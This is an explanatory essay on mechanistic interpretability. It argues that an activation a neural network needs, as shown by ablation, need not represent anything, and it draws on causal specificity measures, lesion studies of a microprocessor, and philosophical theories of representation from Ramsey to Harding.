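# When an activation is necessary to a neural network but does not represent anything

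## What does it mean to say that an activation matters, or that it represents something?

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations, and a large language model computes millions of them for a single sentence. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain how trained networks work by finding out what these numbers do. Researchers in this field make two kinds of claim about an activation. The first is causal, that the activation matters because the network fails at some task when they remove it. The second is about meaning, that the activation represents something, such as the grammatical number of a noun or the sentiment of a film review. A network can depend on an activation that represents nothing, so the second claim needs its own evidence, but researchers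 often infer it from the first without further argument.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, describe the version in Meta's Llama models, whose design shaped many later open models. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table then supplies a vector, a list of d numbers, for each token. From there the model carries one vector per token position through a stack of blocks, 64 of them in the model Llama 2 7B. Attention blocks alternate with feed-forward blocks, and every block keeps the vector it receives and adds something to it:

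h(next) = h + F(norm(h))

Here h is the vector at one position, norm is a rescaling step, and F is the function the block computes. An attention block also uses the vectors at earlier positions.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Blocks only ever add to it, so the stream at any depth is the token's embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. A value that an early block adds stays in the stream until a later block adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by the middle of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so space in the stream is scarce. They also saw hints that some neurons and attention heads perform a kind of memory management by clearing out what other layers have written. In their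 account, the stream's individual coordinates have no special standing, because one could rotate the whole space, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions in the stream as well as meaningful single numbers.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention block has several heads, each of which computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position. To update a position, a head takes the dot product of that position's query with the keys at that position and every earlier one. A function called softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to one and determine how much the head takes from each position. The head then uses these weights to average the values, which contain the information being moved, multiplies the result by another matrix and adds it to the stream.

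A feed-forward block works on each position alone. In Llama-type models it computes

F(x) = D · (SiLU(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

where x is the normalised vector, G, U and D are matrices of learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU is a smooth function that returns almost zero for strongly negative numbers and almost the number itself for large positive ones. When an entry of Gx is strongly negative, hardly anything of the matching entry of Ux gets through. When it is large and positive, it multiplies that entry.

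The rescaling step is, in these models, RMSNorm:

RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

The term ‖h‖ is the length of the vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. (Implementations also multiply each coordinate by a learned scale, which one can merge into the next weight matrix.) Normalization gives every vector the same length, √d, so it removes the overall size of h and keeps only its direction. For example, RMSNorm turns a three-number stream (3, 4, 0) into about (1.04, 1.39, 0). If an earlier block had added 100 to the last entry, the stream would be (3, 4, 100), and RMSNorm would turn it into about (0.05, 0.07, 1.73). The next block would then receive the first two entries at about a twentieth of their former size, even though the earlier block didn't change them.

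### What it takes for an activation to matter

To find out whether an activation matters, researchers intervene on it. They run the network, overwrite the activation with another value partway through, let the rest of the computation continue from there, and compare the output with that of an undisturbed run. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, express the result as an indirect effect:

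IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

In this formula, x is the input, z is the activation, z₁ is its natural value, z₂ is the substitute, and m is a number that summarises the output. "Do" marks a value the experimenter imposes. Their example is subject-verb agreement. The input is "The key", and m is the probability of "is" minus the probability of "are". The experimenter takes z₂ from a run on "The keys". If m falls from 0.6 to −0.2 (invented figures), the indirect effect is 0.8 and the model's choice of verb depends heavily on z. The activation may be a single neuron, a whole layer's vector or a chosen set of directions. *PLOT* (2026), a recent paper on locating such variables, calls any of these a "site".

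Researchers commonly replace an activation in one of three ways. Zero ablation sets it to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs. An interchange intervention, as defined in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), runs the network on one input, the base, but sets the activation to the value it would take on another input, the source. Many researchers call this activation patching, though some also use that term for ablations; *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms. The choice of replacement affects what an experiment can show, partly because zero is an unusual value for many activations.

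An activation is causally necessary if removing it makes a particular trained network fail at a given task. Necessity is therefore relative to both the network and the task. Another network with the same abilities may work without any counterpart of the activation, and the first network may not need it for some other task. The definition also doesn't explain why the network needs the activation. The indirect effect is a difference between two outputs, and no term in its formula specifies what the activation z represents, or whether it represents anything.

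### Vehicle, content, target and consumer

A representation is about something, and philosophers have names for its parts. The encyclopedia entry *The Many Problems of Representation* lists a vehicle, a content and, in most cases, a target. In a car's fuel gauge, the vehicle is the position of the needle, the physical state that does the representing. The target is the fuel in the tank, and the content is what the needle's position indicates about that fuel, for instance that the tank is a quarter full. The driver, who looks at the needle to decide whether to stop for petrol, is the consumer of the representation.

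A representation's content can differ from the actual state of its target. If a fuel gauge's needle sticks at a quarter full, its content is still "a quarter full" when the tank is empty, and a driver who relies on it runs out of fuel. The needle can be wrong because it stands for the fuel level. At night the driver needs the bulb that lights the dial as much as the needle, and may run out of fuel if the bulb fails. But the bulb's glow has no content about the tank, so it cannot be wrong about how much fuel is left.

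The consumer of a gauge or photograph is a person who already understands what it shows. A brain or neural network has no such person inside it, so *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) defines the consumer as just the process or entity that takes the state as input and performs the task in question. In a transformer, a later attention head or feed-forward block can be the consumer without understanding anything. Which part counts as the consumer depends on the task under study, and a single state may have several consumers.

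The distinction between vehicle and content also clears up a confusion in interpretability about the word "feature". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers sometimes use the word for a part of the model, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve in an image or positive sentiment in a text. Finding out which contents a model represents therefore takes different evidence from finding out which states do the representing. An ablation acts on a vehicle, or on a candidate for one. If the model breaks, the candidate was doing something, but the ablation leaves open whether it had a content, and which.

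### Three uses of the word "representation"

The question is difficult partly because scientists mean different things by "representation". Baker and colleagues, a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sort the existing uses into three levels.

At the first level, a representation is any state that carries information. A state represents a feature of the world if it varies with that feature and the dependence is not spurious. Any non-constant function of the data counts. In this sense a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and the hidden layers of a network represent its input. This definition is easy to apply, and engineers can use it to compare encodings without first settling a philosophical question. But it gives a single state too many contents. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one equally represents an edge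 in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture. The definition also leaves no room for error. Someone who puts on prism glasses will reach to the wrong side of a cup, and we would like to say that their visual system misrepresents where the cup is. But their visual system carries as much information as before, so the first level cannot count this as misrepresentation.

The second level adds the requirement that the system could use the information. The information must be relevant to the system's goals or be in a form that later stages could use, and many researchers require both. A state can meet either condition without the other. Signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, which is useful, but extracting it takes much more processing. A rat's brain may encode the texture of a maze's walls in an accessible form, even though texture doesn't help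 the rat find its way out. Researchers usually test for this level by training a simple classifier, most often a linear one, to predict some property from the activations. Interpretability researchers call such a classifier a probe. A successful probe shows that the information is available, but not that any part of the system uses it.

At the third level, the system uses the state, meaning that the state causally affects later processing or behaviour. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with a person who watches a field of moving dots and judges their overall direction. Many states in the visual system carry information about the direction of single dots or small clusters, but only some contribute to the judgement, and only those are representations of direction at the third level. Evidence of this causal effect has to come from intervention. Neuroscientists treat the brain area MT as representing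 motion in part because altering its activity alters a monkey's decisions.

Baker and colleagues say explicitly that the third level does not close the gap between mattering and representing, because showing that a state has a causal role does not by itself establish the format or content of the representation. They give the example of the optic tectum, a region of the frog's brain. Researchers have known for decades that it responds to small dark moving spots and controls the snap at prey, but they still disagree about whether its activity means something like "frog food" or something like "small moving object". A stroke in this region would also change how the frog hunts, but nobody would say that it did so because of what it represented. If an experimenter stimulated just the right neurons and the frog snapped at a worm that was not there, the effect would depend on what the activity represented.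 Both brain states change behaviour, so to tell them apart, one has to show that the system uses the state in the particular way one would expect if it had the proposed content.

Baker and colleagues think each of the three levels suits different research projects, and they don't rank one above another. They also give some evidence that scientists are aware of the differences. In an informal poll at a neuroscience conference in 2024, they asked visitors to their poster which notion they had in mind when thinking about representations and which they used in their publications. Some people thought in terms of use but published in terms of usability, and no one reported the reverse.

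### The sense that is in question

When a researcher removes an activation, watches the model fail and then names what the activation represents, they are claiming that it is a representation of that thing, meaning an internal state that stands for something other than itself and that the system uses because it stands for that thing. The reason for the use is the most important part of this definition. A network may use a state because it is large or because it never changes, and then the use does not depend on anything the state stands for.

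Machine-learning researchers mostly use the word "representation" loosely. Williams and colleagues note that it can refer to any intermediate pattern of activation, whether or not the pattern has a clear role in encoding content, though they suspect that people chose the word because they assumed such a role. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, defend the loose usage as well suited to engineering. It is fine for describing layers, as in one canonical definition that they quote. That definition describes deep learning as a set of "representation-learning" methods, in which each layer turns the representation below it into a slightly more abstract one.

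Calling every hidden state a representation does not help us decide whether a necessary activation represents anything, because no ablation, swap or probe could show that it doesn't. The more careful first-level definition excludes only states that are strictly constant. An activation that takes the same value on every input carries no information about the input, so it fails even this permissive test, yet the network may collapse without it. An activation can therefore be necessary without representing anything, even if we don't adopt a more demanding theory of content.

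The loose usage causes problems when people use it to support a conclusion in the strict sense. Landau and Keren examine a prominent case, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues (2024), who proposed it, measured how similarly different models arrange the same inputs in their activation spaces. They found that the similarity grows as models improve, and proposed that the models are converging on the structure of reality. The measurements concern representations in the engineering sense. They are not enough to support the proposal, because similar arrangements do not determine what any state is about. Landau and Keren ask for an account of which states carry content, how they contribute to success and failure at tasks, and how later parts of the model use them. Someone who labels a single activation after an ablation needs the same kind of account for that activation.

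Such a label has rivals. The architecture of a transformer suggests at least five jobs that an activation could do, and do indispensably, whether or not it also stands for something:

- A constant is an activation whose value hardly changes with the input, so that it works like a bias parameter; Sun and colleagues describe near-constant states in language models as "implicit parameters".
- A gate determines whether or how strongly another signal passes, as the entries of Gx do for those of Ux.
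- A normalisation signal sets the scale by which the network divides or multiplies other activations, as the entry of 100 did under RMSNorm.
- An accumulator holds a running sum of contributions, as the residual stream does by construction.
- A scratch state is working space for intermediate results, which later blocks may clear and use again.

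## Why does a failure after removing a state not show what the state represents?

A failure after removing a state shows that the system needs the state for the task, but not what the state represents. Suppose a researcher sets one activation in a language model to zero and finds that the model can no longer sort favourable film reviews from hostile ones. The researcher may well conclude that the activation represents sentiment, because the model needs it for a task about sentiment. This follows only if every state a system needs for a task represents what the task is about. A film critic deprived of oxygen also can't tell favourable reviews from hostile ones, but oxygen doesn't represent sentiment. The mistake is easier to make about an activation whose function is unknown than about oxygen, whose role in the body is well understood.

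### A howling radio

The British psychologist Richard Gregory raised this objection against brain research in 1961, in a chapter called "The brain as an engineering problem". In a 2006 interview, *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, he explained it again with the example of a radio. If someone takes a part out of a radio, the radio may start to howl, but that doesn't make the part a howl suppressor. Gregory complained that when a patient lost a piece of brain and developed a symptom, many neurologists supposed that the missing piece had been preventing the symptom. In his view, removing a part leaves a different system, in which each remaining part works differently because its surroundings have changed.

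For example, many radios contain a capacitor that keeps the supply voltage steady for several amplifying stages. Without it, a strong signal in the last stage disturbs the voltage at the first stage, which amplifies the disturbance and passes it on again, until the loudspeaker howls. An engineer could not tell from the howl that the capacitor's job is to steady the voltage.

Removing an activation can disturb a network in the same indirect way. If an experimenter zeroes the 100 in the earlier example stream (3, 4, 100), RMSNorm shrinks the other two entries far less, and the next block receives them about twenty times larger. The model may then fail because of these oversized entries, even if the 100 had nothing to do with the subject of the task.

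### Breaking a microprocessor one transistor at a time

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a machine that engineers understand completely. Jonas and Kording used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors in an early Atari console's processor to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. In their lesion study, they took one transistor at a time and forced its input high, so that it stayed on. They then started each game and checked whether the system drew the first picture.

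With 1,560 of the transistors, the fault stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games, 186 stopped only one, and 1,565 made no difference. (These published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

A transistor that the chip needs for Donkey Kong, but for neither of the other games, need not represent anything about Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading", even though the evidence is excellent by the standards of a lesion study, since the damage is exact, the simulation has no noise, and the other two games serve as controls. The transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding binary digits, that any program can use. For example, a transistor might help to carry a 1 from one column of a binary addition to the next. If Donkey Kong performs an addition during start-up in which a wrong carry is fatal, and the other two games do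 not, removing that transistor will stop only Donkey Kong. The game is Donkey Kong because of the instructions that the processor reads from memory. The transistor's state represents a carry at most, and a fourth game might depend on the same carry.

Recording a transistor's activity as well as removing it may still not show what the transistor represents. Jonas and Kording counted how often the transistors switched on and compared this with the brightness of the pixel that the system had last drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, as a neuron in the visual cortex might be. But Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that the five they picked as examples have no direct connection with the pixel's brightness. They suspect that the tuning came from differences between stages of the game. So a part can be necessary for a task, or correlate with something in it, without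 representing anything in the task.

The analogy with brains and neural networks is limited because a transistor is a very small part, and few people would expect one to represent anything as complex as a game. Jonas and Kording grant that damage to a larger unit, such as the whole graphics chip, might separate functions more sensibly, but they deny that knowing where a function is located amounts to understanding it. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) makes a similar point with a story about a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer. She picks out the few that fail specifically at video and finds that their damage overlaps at the video card. She has identified a part that the computers need for video, but she still doesn't know how it produces a picture.

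Jonas and Kording also tested only three programs, all during startup. They expect lesions to be more informative when the experimenter controls which code the chip runs, for instance by making it repeat a single mathematical operation. Interpretability researchers have more of this kind of control than most neuroscientists, because they can choose a model's inputs freely and run the same input as often as they like.

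### Prerequisites and contents

Researchers who study the neural basis of consciousness have a similar problem, and they separate the prerequisites of an experience from the states that determine its content. Damage to certain parts of the brainstem can put a person into a coma, where they can't see faces, so the brainstem activity that keeps people awake is necessary for seeing a face. But it is just as necessary for seeing a house or hearing a violin, and it doesn't determine which of these an awake person experiences.

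To find the states that do, researchers compare different experiences in people who are awake throughout. In one common experiment they show a face to one eye and a house to the other. The person then sees the face for a few seconds, then the house, then the face again, although the pictures stay the same. Brain activity that changes along with the experience is a candidate for fixing its content, while activity that stays the same can at best be a prerequisite. (Some of the changing activity may come after the experience, for example because the person is preparing to report what they see.)

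Biologists make a related distinction between instructive causes, which determine what cells build, and permissive causes, which only trigger an ability the cells already have. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott, 2017) gives an example. In 1924, Spemann and Mangold transplanted a small cluster of cells into a salamander egg, and the embryo grew a second head. Biologists first supposed that the cluster had sent instructions for building the head. Later experiments showed that the surrounding cells could already build one and the cluster had only triggered it, so the cluster was a permissive cause.

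### Measuring how much a cause controls

The philosopher James Woodward suggested that permissive causes are generally less specific than instructive ones. In *Causation in biology* (2010), he counted a cause as specific, in the sense relevant here, to the extent that it gives fine-grained control over its effect. He too used the example of a radio. The tuning dial lets a listener choose among many stations, while the on–off switch only determines whether there is any sound.

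Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, turned this idea into a number. They define the specificity of a cause C for an effect E as the mutual information between interventions on C and the resulting values of E:

I(Ĉ; E) = Σ p(ĉ) · p(e | ĉ) · log₂ [ p(e | ĉ) / p(e) ]

The hat marks a value that an experimenter imposes, like the "do" in the formula for the indirect effect. p(ĉ) is the probability that the experimenter chooses the setting c, p(e | ĉ) is the probability of the effect e under that setting, and p(e) is the probability of e across all settings. The sum runs over all pairs of settings and effects. The result is in bits, where one bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely options.

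Calcott calculates the specificity of a radio dial with eight positions, each tuned to a different station. The possible effects are the eight stations and silence. With the radio on and all positions equally likely, each station has an overall probability of 1/8. Turning the dial to a station raises its probability to 1. The logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities is log₂ 8 = 3 for every position, so the dial has a specificity of 3 bits.

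If the switch is on half the time and the dial's position is random, silence has an overall probability of 1/2 and each station has one of 1/16. Switching the radio off raises the probability of silence from 1/2 to 1, and switching it on raises that of each station from 1/16 to 1/8. Each setting doubles the probabilities of the effects it allows, and log₂ 2 = 1, so the switch has a specificity of 1 bit. A two-position switch can't have a specificity above 1 bit, however many stations there are.

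A radio plays station five only if it is switched on and its dial is set to that station. Let the summary m in the formula for the indirect effect be 1 if station five is playing and 0 otherwise. Switching the radio off or turning the dial to another station lowers m from 1 to 0. The indirect effect is 1 in both cases, even though the dial selects the station and the switch only lets the radio play.

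Ablation reveals little about what an activation represents because it compares only two conditions, the activation intact and the activation removed, and a cause with two conditions has at most 1 bit of specificity. On any given input, ablation therefore can't distinguish an activation that works like an on–off switch from one that works like a dial. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to try many values and check whether the output changes in correspondingly different ways. For instance, the near-constant activations in language models have a specificity close to zero if the experimenter imposes only values that they naturally take, even though removing them can make the model fail.

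Specificity depends on which settings the experimenter tries and how often. Griffiths and colleagues show that it is not well defined until each setting has a probability. When the radio is off, Calcott's dial has a specificity of zero, because every position produces silence. If the radio is on half the time, the dial's specificity for the sound is 1.5 bits. If it is on 99 percent of the time, the dial's specificity is 2.97 bits and the switch's is 0.08. A researcher who reports the specificity of an activation therefore has to say which inputs and replacement values they used.

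Calcott argues that comparing two such numbers does not capture the difference between permissive and instructive causes. If a radio has only four stations and is on half the time, the dial and the switch both score 1 bit, though they still have different roles. He proposes examining how the switch changes the dial's control over the sound. With eight stations, turning the radio on raises the dial's control from 0 bits to 3, which describes the switch's role better than its own 1 bit does.

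### What specificity leaves out

Specificity measures how much control a cause has over an effect. The formula does not include what the cause represents, so a cause can score highly without representing anything. When a language model writes a story, it usually picks each token at random from a list of likely ones, and a number called the seed determines the outcome of these picks. If eight equally likely seeds lead to eight different stories, the seed has 3 bits of specificity for the story, as much as the dial has for the station. But if seed 7 leads to a story about a dragon, the seed still does not represent a dragon and cannot be wrong about one.

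A sounding smoke alarm, by contrast, represents smoke despite its low specificity. The alarm is either silent or sounding, so it has at most 1 bit of specificity for what people in the house do, no more than the radio's switch has for the sound. Yet it can be wrong, as when steam from the shower sets it off. Unlike the switch, the alarm is connected with smoke, and people use that connection. A measure of how finely the alarm controls their behaviour captures neither fact, and a theory of representation has to supply both.

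There is also some disagreement about what a measure of specificity should capture. Woodward connected specificity with fine-grained influence and also with an ideal of one cause for one effect. Bourrat (2019), in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, argues that the word covers at least two concepts and that existing measures have mostly captured one of them. A dial with sixteen positions, two for each of the eight stations, has the same 3 bits as the eight-position dial, although its positions no longer match the stations one to one. Bourrat's measure builds on the variation of information, which adds the uncertainty about the cause given the effect to the uncertainty about the effect given the cause. This sum is 0 for the eight-position dial and 1 bit for the sixteen-position dial. The difference would matter to a researcher who claims that every value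 of an activation has its own meaning. But the new measure still relates a cause only to its effect, so the random seed would do just as well on it as the eight-position dial.

### A network can use a state that it does not need

A network may need a state that represents nothing, but it can also use a representation that it doesn't need. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains this with an example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have broken it, so someone who removes one rock at a time will find that neither made a difference.

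A network can behave like this when two activations feed into a function that levels off. Suppose that two neurons, a and b, each take the value 1 if the subject of a sentence is plural and 0 if it is singular. The choice of verb depends on a later neuron that computes σ(8a + 8b − 4), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When a and b are both 1, the later neuron's output is almost exactly 1. If an experimenter sets only a or only b to 0, the output falls to just 0.98, but setting both to 0 brings it down to 0.02. Ablating one neuron at a time would therefore suggest that neither has anything to do with plurals.

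It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Mueller cites evidence that redundancy is common in trained networks, such as the fact that engineers can prune many networks without much loss of performance. But according to Mueller, nobody had yet demonstrated a case like the two rocks in a large language model. When several components push the output in the same direction, their effects usually add up, and then removing any one of them has a measurable effect.

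Researchers have found backup components in real models, however. One component performs a function, and a second takes over when an experimenter removes the first, much as Billy's rock would have hit if Suzy's had not arrived first. Mueller expects an ablation to find the first component and miss the backup. That is right if the backup compensates for only part of the loss. If it compensates fully, the output stays the same, and the researcher may dismiss the first component too, even though the undisturbed network was using it.

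Ablation is a simple method that can miss a few components, and Mueller argues that these misses may not be random. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, ablation studies will systematically overlook the more redundant kinds and give a skewed picture of what a model represents.

A researcher can also miss a state by looking only at the model's final output. Mueller borrows another example from philosophy, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would have survived without the boulder anyway. A similar case arose in Pythia 70M, a small language model. Marks and colleagues had mapped the components it uses to continue a numbered list, such as writing 4 after 1, 2 and 3. Each component was a direction in activation space that a separate network had extracted.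 Their map included a component for counting upwards, but nothing that led up to it. When Mueller repeated the analysis and measured effects on this component instead of on the model's output, a chain of earlier components appeared. Some responded to particular numbers, later ones to sequences of numbers, and still later ones to increasing sequences. Mueller assigned these labels by hand, partly by looking at what activates each component, so they are as open to doubt as any other label.

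Researchers could in principle find every redundant state by removing components in all possible combinations. But a model with 100 attention heads has 4,950 pairs of heads and more than 10³⁰ combinations in total. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds up a set of components one at a time, and also inserting states where they are absent. In the example with the plural neurons, the experimenter would give the model a sentence with a singular subject and set a to 1. The later neuron's output would rise from 0.02 to 0.98, revealing an influence that removing a did not show.

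## What must a state do to stand for something?

Philosophers have tried to specify how a state must be connected to a thing, and how it must be used, to represent that thing as a smoke alarm represents smoke. They disagree most about simple detectors, which respond to one thing and trigger another. Many activations in a neural network look like detectors of this kind.

### Ramsey's challenge

In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) argues that anyone who describes a physical state as a representation has to explain what the state does in its system that makes it one. He calls this the job description challenge. It grew out of a question he asked in the mid-1980s as a graduate student in San Diego, where researchers were developing the neural networks then known as connectionist models. People often shrugged and answered "what else could they be doing?" when he asked how the internal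 nodes of these networks functioned as representations.

A theory of content specifies what a state would represent if it represented anything, but not whether it does. For example, a researcher may propose that a neuron's content is "this review is favourable" because the neuron is most active on favourable reviews, without establishing that the neuron represents anything.

In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ward (2026) draws two constraints on a good answer from Ramsey's discussion. The answer should fit the things people already call representations, such as maps, books and compass needles. It should also be neither so strict that it rules out states that scientists usefully describe as representations, nor so lax that almost everything qualifies.

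Ramsey thinks much of neuroscience and connectionist modelling is too lax about what counts as a representation, because it relies on what he calls the receptor notion. A receptor is a state that a condition in the environment reliably activates, such as a brain cell that fires whenever an edge is in view. But the immune system also responds reliably to infections, and nobody thinks its job is to represent them. In Ramsey's view, receptors are merely "relay circuits or causal mediators" that pass an effect along. Ward describes a counterpart on the output side called a trigger. The heart's contractions reliably distribute oxygen around the body, but they don't represent a command to distribute it. Ward argues, however, that some states that direct behaviour do have a content of their own.

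Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, make a similar point with a row of falling dominoes. The second tile's fall indicates that the first has fallen, and it makes the third fall. But the second tile's fall is enough to explain why the third falls, because it already includes whatever effect the first tile had. Saying that the second tile represents the first adds nothing to the explanation.

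Earlier layers set an activation's value, and the activation affects later layers, but this may not be enough to make it a representation. By 2017, Ramsey was complaining that the representational theory of mind was turning into the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind" (quoted in Yetman 2025, *Representation in large language models*). A researcher who infers from an ablation that an activation represents something is assuming that causal relevance is enough.

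Ramsey does accept some internal representations. His best examples come from classical computer models of the mind, in which symbols stand for the parts of a situation that the program simulates. For instance, a program might work out how two people are related by following the links in a stored family tree. He concluded that classical models contain representations and that connectionist networks generally do not.

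In a review also titled *Representation Reconsidered*, Grush (2008) objects that this conclusion conflates two separate questions, what architecture a system has and what kind of state it contains. Some non-classical systems also use internal models, such as those in control theory that predict the result of a movement before it happens. If Grush is right, we can't tell from the architecture alone whether a neural network contains representations, and have to examine particular states.

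Ward cites several philosophers who think Ramsey dismissed receptors too quickly, including one who counts detectors as representations if they are part of a cognitive system. *Representation Re-construed* proposes that scientists ascribe natural representations only to systems they view as organisms, which would explain why they don't count Ramsey's absurd examples as representations. On that proposal, whether an activation in a language model qualifies would depend partly on how we view the whole model.

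### Dretske, Millikan and Shea

Fred Dretske, whom Ramsey discusses at length, gave the best-known defence of receptors. In a 1988 book, Dretske said that a state indicates a condition if, given the state and some fixed background circumstances, the condition is certain to hold. Indication in this sense can't be wrong, so it is not yet representation. A state becomes a representation when something recruits it as a cause of some output because of what it indicates. It then has the function of indicating that condition, and it can fail to do so.

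Dretske's example was a thermostat containing a metal strip that bends with the temperature. The manufacturer made the strip part of the furnace's switch because its bending indicates how warm the room is. If someone holds a match to the strip, it bends as if the room were warm, so it misrepresents the room's temperature.

*Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* (Dretske, 2004) explains the same idea by distinguishing two kinds of cause. When someone moves a computer mouse, the movement is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement. The hardware and the program are structuring causes, because they are why moving the mouse moves the cursor. In the thermostat, the bending of the strip triggers the furnace, and the strip's connection with temperature explains why the manufacturer wired the strip to the furnace. An ablation can show that later layers depend on an activation,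 but it gives no evidence about why training made them depend on it.

In a neural network, training does the recruiting, and we can write down what it responds to. Suppose that an activation a feeds into a later unit through a weight w. Let δ be the rate at which the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, rises when that unit's input rises. Gradient descent, the standard training method, then changes the weight in proportion to the average of a · δ over the training examples:

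Δw ∝ −mean(a · δ) = −[mean(a) · mean(δ) + cov(a, δ)]

The last term is the covariance, which measures how far a and δ rise and fall together. If the later unit makes the verdict "favourable" more likely, for example, δ is negative on favourable reviews and positive on hostile ones. A neuron that is more active on favourable reviews has a negative covariance with δ, so this term increases its weight. For a constant activation the covariance is zero, and the weight changes only with the average of δ, as a bias parameter would. Training therefore can't have recruited the constant for indicating anything about particular inputs, so under Dretske's theory the constant doesn't represent anything.

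Dretske's theory is less successful at excluding relays. Ramsey did not accept that its additional condition turns a receptor into a representation, and relays give a reason to doubt it. An engineer may install a relay precisely because one event reliably sets it off, but the relay still only passes on an effect. To exclude it, Dretske would have to distinguish recruiting a state for what it indicates from recruiting it for what sets it off, and these are hard to tell apart in a simple detector.

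Ruth Millikan's theory defines a sign's content in terms of its consumer, the system that responds to the sign. The content is the condition that has to hold for that response to do what it evolved or learned to do. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover. Diving protects them only if there is danger, so the slap means danger. It can mean this even if most slaps are false alarms, because the content depends on what diving is for.

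The dive also requires oxygen in the beavers' blood, but the slap doesn't mean that there is oxygen. In Millikan's theory, differences between signs have to match differences in the world. The time and place of a slap match those of a danger, and different honeybee dances match different locations of food. A constant has no differences to match, so it has no such content, even if later blocks can't work without it. A relay also has none if its consumer can do its job whether or not the relay matches some condition elsewhere. But if a relay passes on an alarm and the consumer needs the alarm to be right, Millikan's theory seems to allow the relay the same content as the alarm. So the theory excludes fewer relays than Ramsey would.

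In a 2018 book, Nicholas Shea connects what a state represents with success at a task. Harding summarises Shea's theory in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. The task must be one the system performs robustly because learning or selection has stabilised it. A component represents a condition if it correlates with that condition and the correlation helps to explain how the system performs the task. The correlation must hold for a single underlying reason, which rules out coincidences, and it must explain the success directly rather than through a correlation with something else.

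One of Shea's examples is a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder under many conditions. If we describe only its muscles and neurons, we need a different explanation for each route, but a single explanation covers them all if the squirrel represents its goal and the layout of its surroundings.

A constant fails Shea's test because it correlates with nothing, so although it may help the system succeed, it doesn't do so through a correlation with the world. The capacitor in the howling radio also fails, since a steady supply voltage explains the clear sound whatever the station is broadcasting. But an edge-detecting cell passes if its correlation with edges explains how the animal recognises objects. Shea would therefore accept some of the receptors that Ramsey dismisses, and researchers can investigate whether each one's correlation with the world explains the system's success.

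All three theories rely on how a state came to have its role. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya object that this history lies outside the system and can't cause anything within it now. They want the system itself to be able to discover its mistakes, as a person who mistakes a rope for a snake can by looking again. Their example is a network that judges age from photographs by detecting wrinkles. If it classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as old, it has made no mistake from its own perspective, because the wrinkles really are in the picture. By this standard, no feed-forward network, whose signals pass through the layers once without looping back, represents anything.

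Dretske or Shea could reply that the network is wrong because training shaped it to judge age, not wrinkles. This reply is easier to support for a neural network than for an animal, because researchers can know the training objective exactly. But Harding notes that current language models go through several stages of training with different objectives, and also perform tasks that no stage optimised them for, so it may be unclear which task determines what a state represents.

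### Harding's three criteria

Harding takes conditions that many philosophers accept and turns them into tests for language models. Her setting is a network that performs a task, which consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. She divides the network in two at the activation under study:

h(x) = Enc(x)  and  output(x) = Dec(h(x))

The encoder, Enc, is everything that computes the activation vector h(x) from the input x. The decoder, Dec, is everything that computes the output from h(x). In a transformer, h(x) could be the residual stream at a chosen layer and position, with the layers below as the encoder and the layers above as the decoder. The candidate representation is the whole pattern of activations across the task's inputs, because a single vector conveys information only by contrast with the vectors the network might have computed instead.

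This pattern represents a property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, if it meets three criteria:

- Information: the pattern of activations carries information about the property.
- Use: the network uses this information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

The use criterion requires the network to use the information a state carries, not just the state itself. Yetman illustrates the difference with a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the city's streets, and a visitor can use that information to find the way. Someone could also use the map to soak up spilled milk. The map might be indispensable for this if there were no other paper in the house, and it would still carry its information, but a map of Paris or a blank sheet would absorb the milk just as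 well. If we took the map away and the milk ran onto the floor, we would learn that the map had been useful, but not whether anyone was reading it.

Harding tests for information by checking whether a probe can predict the property on inputs it was not trained on. A constant activation fails this test, which comes before any test of whether the network uses the activation.

Testing for use is harder, because we don't know how the decoder reads the property. Harding lets probes stand in for it. She considers every successful probe that might plausibly read the activation as the decoder does, for instance probes that are linear and no larger than they need to be. An edit to the activation meets her condition for ablation if it makes all these probes less certain about the property:

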